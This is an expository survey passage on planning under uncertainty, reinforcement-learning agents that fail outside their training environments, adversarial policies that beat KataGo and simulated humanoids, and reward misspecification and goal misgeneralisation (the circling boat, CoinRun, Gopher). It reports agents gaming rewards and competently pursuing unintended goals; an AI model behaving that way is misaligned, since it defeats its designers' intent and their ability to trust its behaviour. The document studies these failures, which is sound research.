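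Exact solutions soon become impractical, so practical systems use approximations. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million states, so each belief consists of about a million numbers. The number of possible policies grows even faster, because a policy has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. With three actions, two possible observations and only five steps, a policy has 31 decision points, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, different policies. Good algorithms discard most of these without examining them, but in 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is at least as hard as many problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

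Better algorithms would not help with a possibility that the designer left out. For example, the crockery might be in neither cupboard. If the model has no state for that, its probability starts at zero and stays there, because each update only multiplies it. Readings that keep alternating between left and right would make a person suspicious, but the robot's belief only moves back and forth between the two cupboards.

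Suppose "neither" starts with a probability of 2%, and that if it is true, the sensor indicates each side half the time. Ten evenly split readings then raise its probability to about 16%, and twenty raise it to about 64%. Even a small starting probability can therefore be enough for the agent to come to favor an unexpected explanation. But the designer still has to specify how the sensor would behave in that case, which is difficult when nobody has thought of it.

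### Ignoring the probabilities and replanning

FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, with a method that discarded the probabilities. The result was embarrassing because exact reasoning about uncertainty took so much computation. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes how the program removes chance from the problem by keeping only the most likely outcome of each action. A fast conventional planner called FF then finds a plan, which the program follows until it reaches a state the plan did not predict. It then makes a new plan from that state.

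Replanning lets an agent detect and recover from some failures that would go unnoticed if it planned only once. If the robot carries the tray to the table and sees that the cup has moved too, it can plan again with the cup in its new position. But the agent has to observe the unexpected change, and the faulty operator stays in the description, though some later planners use learning at this point. In the competition, a server sent the planners the correct state after every action, so they could not miss an unexpected change.

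Each planner had up to 30 attempts at each problem. Of the 20 problems in the results that Yoon and colleagues report, 14 were versions of Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks, or Boxworld, which involves delivering boxes. In both, a mishap such as a dropped block or a truck in the wrong city only causes a delay. The table shows how much the mix of problems mattered by comparing the number of successful attempts by FF-Replan and mGPT, a competitor that, unlike FF-Replan, took probabilities into account.

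| Problems | FF-Replan | mGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Blocksworld and Boxworld | 86% | 36% |
| 6 others | 30% | 59% |
| All 20 | 69% | 43% |

If the competition had contained 6 problems of the first group and 14 of the second, and each entrant had kept its success rate within each group, mGPT would have led by 52% to 47%. This count is cruder than a full evaluation, and six problems are a small sample. Still, the ranking depended heavily on which problems the organisers happened to include.

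Two of the six problems show different weaknesses. In an air travel problem, each journey needs a "complete" action that seldom succeeds but can be repeated. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so FF-Replan found no plan and failed all 30 attempts. A later version, which treats every possible outcome as a separate action that the planner can choose, succeeded in all 30. In the exploding version of Blocksworld, putting a block down may set off an explosion that destroys what is underneath, which can make the goal unreachable. The original version ignored the explosions and succeeded 3 times, while the later one planned as if it could prevent them and succeeded 5 times. None of the other planners succeeded, so calculating with probabilities did not guarantee success either.

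Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux worked out in 2007 which planning problems need probabilities. According to a summary by the blogger treszkai, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem must have more than one route to the goal, a choice that affects which route the agent takes, and a dead end (a state from which the goal is unreachable) that the agent can avoid only by choosing well. The dead end must be a possible result of actions that could also lead to the goal, because otherwise any planner that looks for the goal would avoid it.

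Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone is certain to put the ladder back, making it safe to climb down. Climbing down without the ladder carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. FF-Replan chooses the unaided climb because its most likely outcome is success and it takes one step instead of two. Letting the planner use any possible outcome, rather than only the most likely one, doesn't change this choice, because the one-step plan is still the shortest. Replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

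One remedy is to give each outcome a penalty of −log p, where p is its probability, so that less likely outcomes get larger penalties. The unaided climb then has a penalty of 0.51 and the safe route has none. That solves this problem but not others, because it scores a single sequence of events and ignores the chance to try again. Suppose a stiff door opens on half of all pulls, while a shortcut works 90% of the time and otherwise breaks the cup. The penalty is 0.69 for one successful pull and 0.11 for the shortcut, so the planner takes the shortcut, even though repeated pulling would open the door with no risk to the cup.

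The lesson for test design is to run a deliberately simple method on a benchmark before drawing conclusions from the scores. Yoon and colleagues recommended using a replanner to help design competition problems on which replanning does badly. Including problems with dead ends does not guarantee this. In the 2006 competition's tyre problems, a flat tyre with no spare ends the journey, yet the later version of FF-Replan, which they ran unofficially, succeeded in 82% of attempts. Many of the problems did not require a careful choice of route, and it seems to have succeeded on others by luck.

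Later competitions favoured planners that consider what may go wrong. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld report in *LRTDP vs. UCT for Online Probabilistic Planning* that four of the five entrants in 2011, including the winner, used UCT, a search method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. But Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner still regard replanning as a strong baseline in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, which is hardly surprising for problems where mistakes can be undone.

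### When the written goal is not the intended one

All of these planners pursue the goal as written, even if it allows the wrong cupboard. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines a written goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it in the robot's world without achieving the intended goal. The planner may not choose that sequence, so a misaligned goal can go unnoticed for a long time.

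In their example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and tea made from them would satisfy the written goal. The user wants good tea and also describes how to make it: fetch the ladder, climb up, take the good leaves, make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. But it can work out what the user expects the plan to achieve by simulating it with a model of the user's beliefs, in which robots can climb. The simulation produces a list of facts about the final situation: there is tea, the leaves are good, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder.

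The method assumes that everything the user wants is on this list. If the robot can achieve the whole list in its own way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those likely to settle the matter soonest. Once it learns that using the ladder doesn't matter, it can look for another way to reach the good leaves. Asking "is that all you want?" would work less well, because people leave out what they take for granted, such as that tea should contain water.

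Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one condition from each goal and altering the model of the user's beliefs. In 13 of them, the robot did not need to ask any questions. The method avoided few questions in Blocksworld, where one problem took an average of 7.3 out of a possible 8. The tea example took 4.2 out of 8. These results are about computation only, since no people took part and a program that knew the true goal answered every question.

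Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extended the idea to rewards. A supervisor wants a robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, but she is wrong about which one that is. She rewards pressing the left-hand switch, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right-hand switch would work, but she would reject it as wrong. In this example, no reward is both effective and acceptable to her, so a robot searching for her "true" reward will not find a usable one. Her expectation that the robot will reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one still makes sense in the real world.

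However, the example depends on rewards being attached to actions. The robot can take no action in the end states, so the supervisor can reward only the presses. If she could reward the safe state itself, a robot that knew the wiring would press the correct switch despite her mistake.

The resulting method is useful even where a suitable reward exists. People tend not to forbid what they think can't happen, such as a robot jumping onto the table. The robot therefore works out which states the best policies would always visit if the user's beliefs were true, and which they would never visit. It treats the first group as possible goals and the second as possibly forbidden, and asks the user only when it can't respect both. In small grid worlds, the largest with over 100 states, it asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that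 treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That version couldn't ask questions, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of asking.

Here too, the correct answers came from a program, and the experimenters supplied the model of the user's beliefs. A real user might misunderstand the fourteenth question, or a robot might have to guess the user's beliefs. The questions also cover only what is already in the description, so a robot with no entry for a glass can't ask whether "cups" includes it.

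## From 2015: reinforcement-learning agents that fit only their training environment

A planner needs an entry for every kind of object it handles. Deep reinforcement learning seemed to remove that requirement, because a neural network could learn from images which things mattered. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play many Atari 2600 games from screen pixels, using the same network design for each. Later agents beat human scores on every game in the standard collection. Such scores looked like evidence of general skill, and Mnih and colleagues had described the task as learning to "generalize past experience to new situations". Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) quote and dispute that description in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

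However, researchers usually tested an agent on the same game it had trained on, so the test contained no new situations. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how little such a test can prove. A program called Brute searched for a good sequence of button presses and replayed it without using any input from the screen. At one time it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

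DQN does look at the screen. For each action a in state s, its network estimates q(s, a), the return that would follow, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step in training, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. Only states that the agent visits produce these corrections. For any other state, the estimate depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

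### Familiar games with one thing changed

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks at the top of the screen. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues changed the layout of the game but not the way the ball and paddle move. They raised the paddle by a few pixels in one version and put a wall in the middle of the screen in another. A third version had a group of bricks that jumped to a new place after each hit, and a fourth had no bricks and three balls to keep in play.

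The Schema Networks paper compared A3C, then a leading deep reinforcement-learning method, with the Schema Network, which learns short rules from play and uses them to plan. Each rule has conditions and an effect, much like a planner's operator. Neither system had trained on the changed versions of the game.

| Average score | Ordinary game | Raised paddle | Middle wall | Moving target | Three balls |
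|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, images only | not reported | 0.6 | 9.6 | 6.8 | −39.4 |
| A3C, images and object labels | not reported | 11.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 | −17.5 |
| Schema Network | 36.3 | 41.4 | 35.2 | 21.4 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network clearly did better, but the table omits A3C's score on the ordinary game, so it does not show how much the changes hurt A3C. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million now common for Atari, so it may never have played the ordinary game well.

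Another of their tests avoids this problem, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Six colours of brick earned a point and two lost one, and during training the bad bricks appeared in random places. For the test, Kansky and colleagues put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A player who had learned which colours earned points would aim for the good side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, against −3.8 for A3C with images only and 1.6 for A3C with object labels, though scores varied widely. But the Schema Network needed a vision system to pick out the objects and a game with no randomness.

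Amidar provides stronger evidence of a drop. The player walks along a grid of line segments, earns points for covering each one for the first time, and avoids five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copy of the game in which they could change one feature before play began. In one example, they marked one segment as already covered, which puts the player slightly closer to finishing the level. A fully trained DQN agent then earned about a tenth of its usual reward. When a few segments were already covered at the start, or the player started in a random place, the agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had covered any segments.

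Agents trained on boards with covered segments reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random starting places reached 90%, so neither change made the game too hard to play. The result for boards with enemies removed is harder to interpret, because even agents trained on them reached only 14%.

Witty and colleagues also compared the network's estimates with the returns the agent received. In the normal game, the errors were small and evenly spread around zero. On the changed boards, the estimates were always too high, and the more the network overestimated, the less reward the agent earned. The agent stood still while its network predicted a good return, so the failure did not show in the estimates.

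### Memorised levels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent can memorise. Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The highest possible reward was 2.1 per maze. The researchers trained each agent on a fixed set of mazes, then tested it on new ones from the same generator.

In a second version, a coin toss decided whether each object in a training maze kept its usual reward or had that reward's sign reversed. The result stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. An object's appearance therefore did not predict its reward, and an agent could do well only by memorising individual mazes.

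| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four agents looked identical in training, but one failed in a new maze. When rewards were random, the agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly.

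Atari researchers already had a check for memorisation called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. This exposes Brute, because one wrong step throws off the rest of its sequence. It did not expose the maze agents, because they had learned what to do at each place in a familiar maze and could carry on from wherever a wrong step left them. Starting them in random places did not expose them either, and only testing them in new mazes did.

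In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. They built CoinRun, a platform game with a generator that can produce billions of levels. In each level, a character starts at the left, gets past obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and only the number of training levels differed. The coin was the only source of reward, so the scores below are in effect percentages of levels completed.

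| Training levels | Basic network: training | Basic: new levels | Gap | Deeper network: training | Deeper: new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

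As training levels were added, the basic network's training score fell and its score on new levels rose. Choosing between these agents by training score would therefore mean picking the one that did worst on new levels. The deeper network was no better than the basic one with 100 training levels but far better with 4,000, so its advantage depended on varied training experience.

The same generator made both the training levels and the new ones, so there was no distribution shift under the mechanism-based definition. Agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels only because 100 levels were too small a sample.

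### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training strengthens whatever leads to reward, so an agent can come to rely on any feature of the image that predicts reward in training. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Blüml and colleagues report earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse. Ordinary training would not correct this, because following the opponent's paddle earns the same points as following the ball.

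Maps of the parts of the image that most affected the agent's choice did not reveal the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for a player who was watching the ball. To find out whether the agent used the ball or the opponent's paddle, the researchers had to separate the two cues. In one version of the game, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

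MYCIN could report that an entry was not on its list of organisms, but a policy network has no list to check inputs against. It turns any image into a number for each action, and the agent acts on those numbers whether the image is a familiar maze or random static. The network may still contain usable information about novelty. Witty and colleagues compared activity in its last layer with activity during training, and found that the agent did worst on the changed boards whose activity was furthest from any in training. An engineer could use that distance to trigger an alarm, but the agent's rule for choosing actions does not use it. Such an alarm might also miss the frozen paddle in Pong, since every object there looks familiar.

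### How a visible task can have a hidden answer

Cobbe and colleagues treated the gap largely as overfitting, as in image classification. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that acting over many steps adds another difficulty. When an agent has trained on only a few levels, a fully observable task becomes in effect partially observable on a new level.

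Suppose a robot has to open doors, and the shape of the handle always shows whether to push or pull. A failed attempt gives a reward of −1 and leaves everything as it was. After training on a few dozen doors, the robot opens all of them on the first try. Then it comes to a door with an unfamiliar handle. Given its experience, the probability is 0.8 that such handles mean "pull" and 0.2 that they mean "push". The robot has 50 attempts.

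| What the robot does at the new door | Cost if the door needs a pull | Cost if it needs a push | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Pulls, then pushes if that fails | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Picks at random each time, pulling with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

The handle shows whether to pull or push the door, but this robot cannot tell which. Pulling is the best choice for a single attempt. But after a failed pull the camera image is unchanged, so a policy that maps each image to one fixed action keeps pulling. Switching to a push amounts to a belief update, in which the failed pull reduces the probability that the door opens by pulling to zero.

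Training does not push the robot to learn the better strategy, because the robot already opens every training door on the first try and never has to recover from a mistake. Standard algorithms also treat the task as fully observed, and a fully observed task always has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness.

A robot without memory can partly compensate by randomizing its actions. Ghosh and colleagues show that in tasks like this one, it should choose each action with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the action is right. Here the ratio is √0.8 to √0.2, or 2 to 1, so it should choose the action more likely to be right with probability 2/3, as shown in the table.

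The same behaviour appeared in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item, lost a point for each wrong answer, and kept guessing until it was right. On new pictures, DQN either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two modified versions did as well as DQN in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the answers from most to least likely.

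Training can also favour a strategy that works less well in new environments. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map of the zoo or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so training favours map reading. If it then reads only 80% of the maps correctly in new zoos, it will do worse there than if it had looked through the windows.

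Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales these to add up to 1. If three policies gave "pull" a probability of 1 and the fourth gave "push" a probability of 1, the combined policy would choose each half the time. On familiar doors, where all four agree, it would choose the action they agree on.

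Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. They chose games where earlier work had found large gaps between scores on training levels and new levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard algorithm, on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained network's, while LEEP's did not.

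LEEP protects the agent only when its four policies disagree. If every training door opened with a pull, all four would pull at the new one, just as a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Retrying also doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

When an agent plays against another, the opponent is part of its environment. The same move in the same position can lead to a different next state if the opponent replies differently, so the factor p(s′ | s, a) shifts even though the rules of the game stay the same.

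Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, exploited this in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by self-play, against versions of themselves, which their designers intended to prepare them for a range of opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents specifically to beat them. The new opponents won reliably with movements that seemed random and uncoordinated, and they produced activity in the victims' networks quite unlike that in a normal match. They could alter what a victim sensed only by moving their own bodies.

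Further training against one such opponent protected the victim from that opponent. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found another opponent that beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that weak play by the victims doesn't explain such defeats in Go. They attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Their attacking programs won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

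The same attackers beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the basic vulnerability. Newly trained attackers also beat the retrained humanoids, so retraining was far from a general defence in either case.

The 97% loss rate is weak evidence of how KataGo does against ordinary opponents, since Wang and colleagues searched for positions that it handles badly. The weakness may hardly matter in a program that people use only to analyse their own games, but it matters a great deal when someone gains by making the agent fail, because average performance is then a poor guide to the failures that person could find.

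### Atari games made easier

An agent may fail on a changed game only because the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues tried to rule this out by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game's memory during play and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother has to reach her joey, and one variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

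About 130 people took part in a test of which changes really made the games easier. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People did better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a different maze.

The deep reinforcement-learning agents did worse on most of the same variations. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. On a broader set of about 30 variations of 17 games, every agent's overall score fell, but IMPALA's average stayed above the human expert level. An agent that starts with a very high score can lose a large fraction of it and still outscore a human expert.

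The comparison with people is uneven. The participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed, and people already know what a parked car is. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so "10 of 15" does not estimate how often an arbitrary change causes trouble. These points weaken the title's comparison with human intelligence, but an agent that struggles to cross a road of stopped cars after training on 200 million frames still has a serious problem.

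Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. This is well supported for Pong, where they changed the suspected cue. In Freeway, the lower score with stationary cars could mean that the agent had relied on the cars' movement, or that its network handled the resulting images badly for some other reason.

They suggest that IMPALA's training algorithm explains its relative robustness. Its network design is another possible cause. IMPALA was the only deep agent in the comparison with a more complex network, and Cobbe and colleagues improved generalisation in CoinRun by adopting IMPALA's network design without changing the training algorithm.

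Some agents first extract a list of objects from the screen. Changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to the way a game works did. The best of these agents, SCoBots, choose actions with decision trees, and their performance fell by about 20% overall. An agent with a good list of objects can still rely on the wrong object. In Pong, agents of this kind also followed the opponent's paddle.

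The problem remains open. *JAXtari* (2026), which builds on HackAtari and presents a faster suite of editable Atari games, still describes generalisation as a central challenge for reinforcement learning.

### Training on varied environments

The main remedy is to vary the training environment so much that shortcuts stop working. Robotics engineers do this through domain randomisation, training the policy in simulation while varying properties such as friction and surface texture. In CoinRun, training on unlimited levels almost eliminated the gap between training and test performance. Smaller measures help too. When Witty and colleagues had their Amidar agent take 50 random actions at the start of each training game, its reward on the changed boards nearly doubled.

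Randomising an environment makes memorisation harder, but Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it also helps by hiding information from the agent during training. If a designer blurs some of the door handles, the robot will sometimes pull a door that needs a push, and will then be rewarded for trying the other direction. The robot still needs a memory to take full advantage of this.

An agent's performance in new environments depends heavily on what the designer varies during training. Varying the agent's starting place within each maze improved its score on new mazes a little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but the agent could still memorise mazes with random rewards. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, adding random actions helped more than the other techniques they tried, but similar randomness did not prevent memorisation in the mazes. Ghosh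 and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can fail badly, because an agent should act more randomly only where it is uncertain, and a fixed amount of noise does not vary with the agent's uncertainty.

Agents also need more training levels to generalize as tasks get harder. In CoinRun, the deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap below 2 points. Cobbe and colleagues also built a maze game in which the agent saw only the area around it and had to remember where it had been. The gap in this game was still 11.7 points with 16,000 mazes and fell below 1 only with 64,000. A simulator can generate that many mazes, but nobody could build that many physical training environments, such as real kitchens.

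Specialised algorithms might reduce the number of environments needed, but their record is mixed. LEEP did better than a standard algorithm on the games its designers chose. Earlier, Packer, Gao and colleagues compared several methods on a common set of tasks in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and found that ordinary algorithms generalised better than those designed to generalise.

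An agent trained on generated levels learns to handle only what the generator varies. Cobbe and colleagues cite a study by Niels Justesen and others in which success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which program had generated the training levels. The designer of a generator has to foresee which features will change in use, much as the designer of a planner has to foresee which objects will turn up. CoinRun's generator varied the obstacles and the length of each level but always put the coin at the far right. An agent therefore could not learn from any number of these levels whether the reward was for reaching the coin or for running to the right.

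## From 2016: ambiguous rewards and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

CoinRun's reward was correct, because the agent earned it only by collecting the coin. In other cases, called reward misspecification, the reward gives a high score to behaviour that nobody wanted. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a boat-racing game in which the agent went round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win. Points and winning usually go together, but in this game a boat could score well without finishing the race.

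In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct but fits more than one goal during training. Langosco and colleagues point out that the two faults can be told apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The circling boat gets a high score, while an agent that runs past the coin gets a low one. A better reward would help the boat, whereas more varied race courses might only make it better at circling. In CoinRun, the reward needs no correction, but the agent needs to train with varied coin positions.

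*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both faults. If the most valuable targets in the boat's training courses were always near the left bank, an agent trained to collect points might learn to keep left. On a new course, it would then neither win the race nor collect points.

### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She has only grass and dirt in mind when she writes the reward. Later the robot comes to a field of lava, which her reward does not cover, and the shortest route to the target crosses it.

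The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ. The features φ could be the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava on the route and whether it ends at the target, and the weights w say how good or bad each of these is. The robot knows the weights that the designer wrote, w̃, and estimates the weights she intended:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the intended weights w before the robot takes the written reward into account. φ̃ is the average features of the robot's routes when it follows the written reward in the training environment, so w·φ̃ measures how well those routes score under the intended reward. β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward she could have written, and dividing by it stops the method from favouring weights that give every route a high score.

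No training route crosses lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight for lava therefore cancels out, and the robot learns nothing about it. The robot does learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would probably have written a reward that sent the robot across it.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely, their average is 0, the same as in the written reward, so a robot that maximises expected reward still takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot choose the route whose worst-case reward is highest. One of the possible weights is −10, so the robot goes round the lava. They acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason.

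The method can also help when two signals agree in training but later disagree, as points and winning did in the boat race. In a second test, two sensors both identified the terrain correctly during training, but later one misread lava as the target and the other misread it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive to the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treated the sensors as equally good evidence and went to the square that both identified as the target.

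In these simulated grid worlds, the method reduced the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled a lava square as the target, which made the lava appear rewarding before the robot began to plan.

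The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) needs a good deal of information. The robot must know the written reward, the alternatives from which the designer chose it, how rewards translate into the robot's behaviour, and which environment the designer had in mind. The designer must also have chosen a reward that works reasonably well in that environment. The set of possible rewards has to include something close to the intended one, because the robot cannot infer a reward outside the set, much as a planner cannot infer a situation missing from its model. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, there might be no weighted sum of the three that penalised only lava. The tests involved no human designers, so they do not show whether the formula describes the mistakes people make.

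### The coin, the cheese and the keys

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places in CoinRun, their trained agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It generally ignored the coin but sometimes collected it by accident. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin on its way to the end, and used this rate as a baseline.

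*CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, shows why such a baseline matters. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, 3.63 percentage points above the baseline of 55.50%. That difference could simply mean that the trained agent was better at surviving monsters and lava. The paper reports that the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

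Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. This is an easy fix once someone has noticed that the coin is always in the same place.

In another game, the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. Although going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward, the mouse continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

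In a third game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. Picking up keys may have been easier to learn as a goal because there are more chances to do it than to open a chest.

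Sometimes it is unclear which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether the agent learned the wrong goal depends on which of these the designer wanted.

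### Whether a policy has a goal

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be trying to move right or trying to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, which supports the explanation that it was trying to move right.

However, the two outputs of the agent's network were inconsistent. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. This makes it hard to identify a single goal for the network, beyond describing what the actor does.

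Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent was pursuing some reward or that it was following a fixed policy with no particular aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable, on average, under the first explanation. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the target's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

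*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the model to have desires or an internal representation of a goal.

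"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" (2022) gives an example from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for each unknown before giving the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

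One could also say that Gopher copied a pattern from its examples. That would not rule out goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns only what the model can do and what it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead analyses such failures in terms of goals that a network represents internally. The difference matters for an agent that predicts the results of its actions and then rates them. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the ratings are wrong, they could also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Someone who sees only its behaviour may not be able to tell whether the predictions or the ratings need fixing.

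The behavioural definition is enough for choosing the next test. With the permeable wall, for example, "heading right" and "heading for the wall" predicted different results. But a description that succeeds in one test may fail in the next. For claims about untested situations, evidence about the network's internal workings would be more useful than another label for its behaviour.

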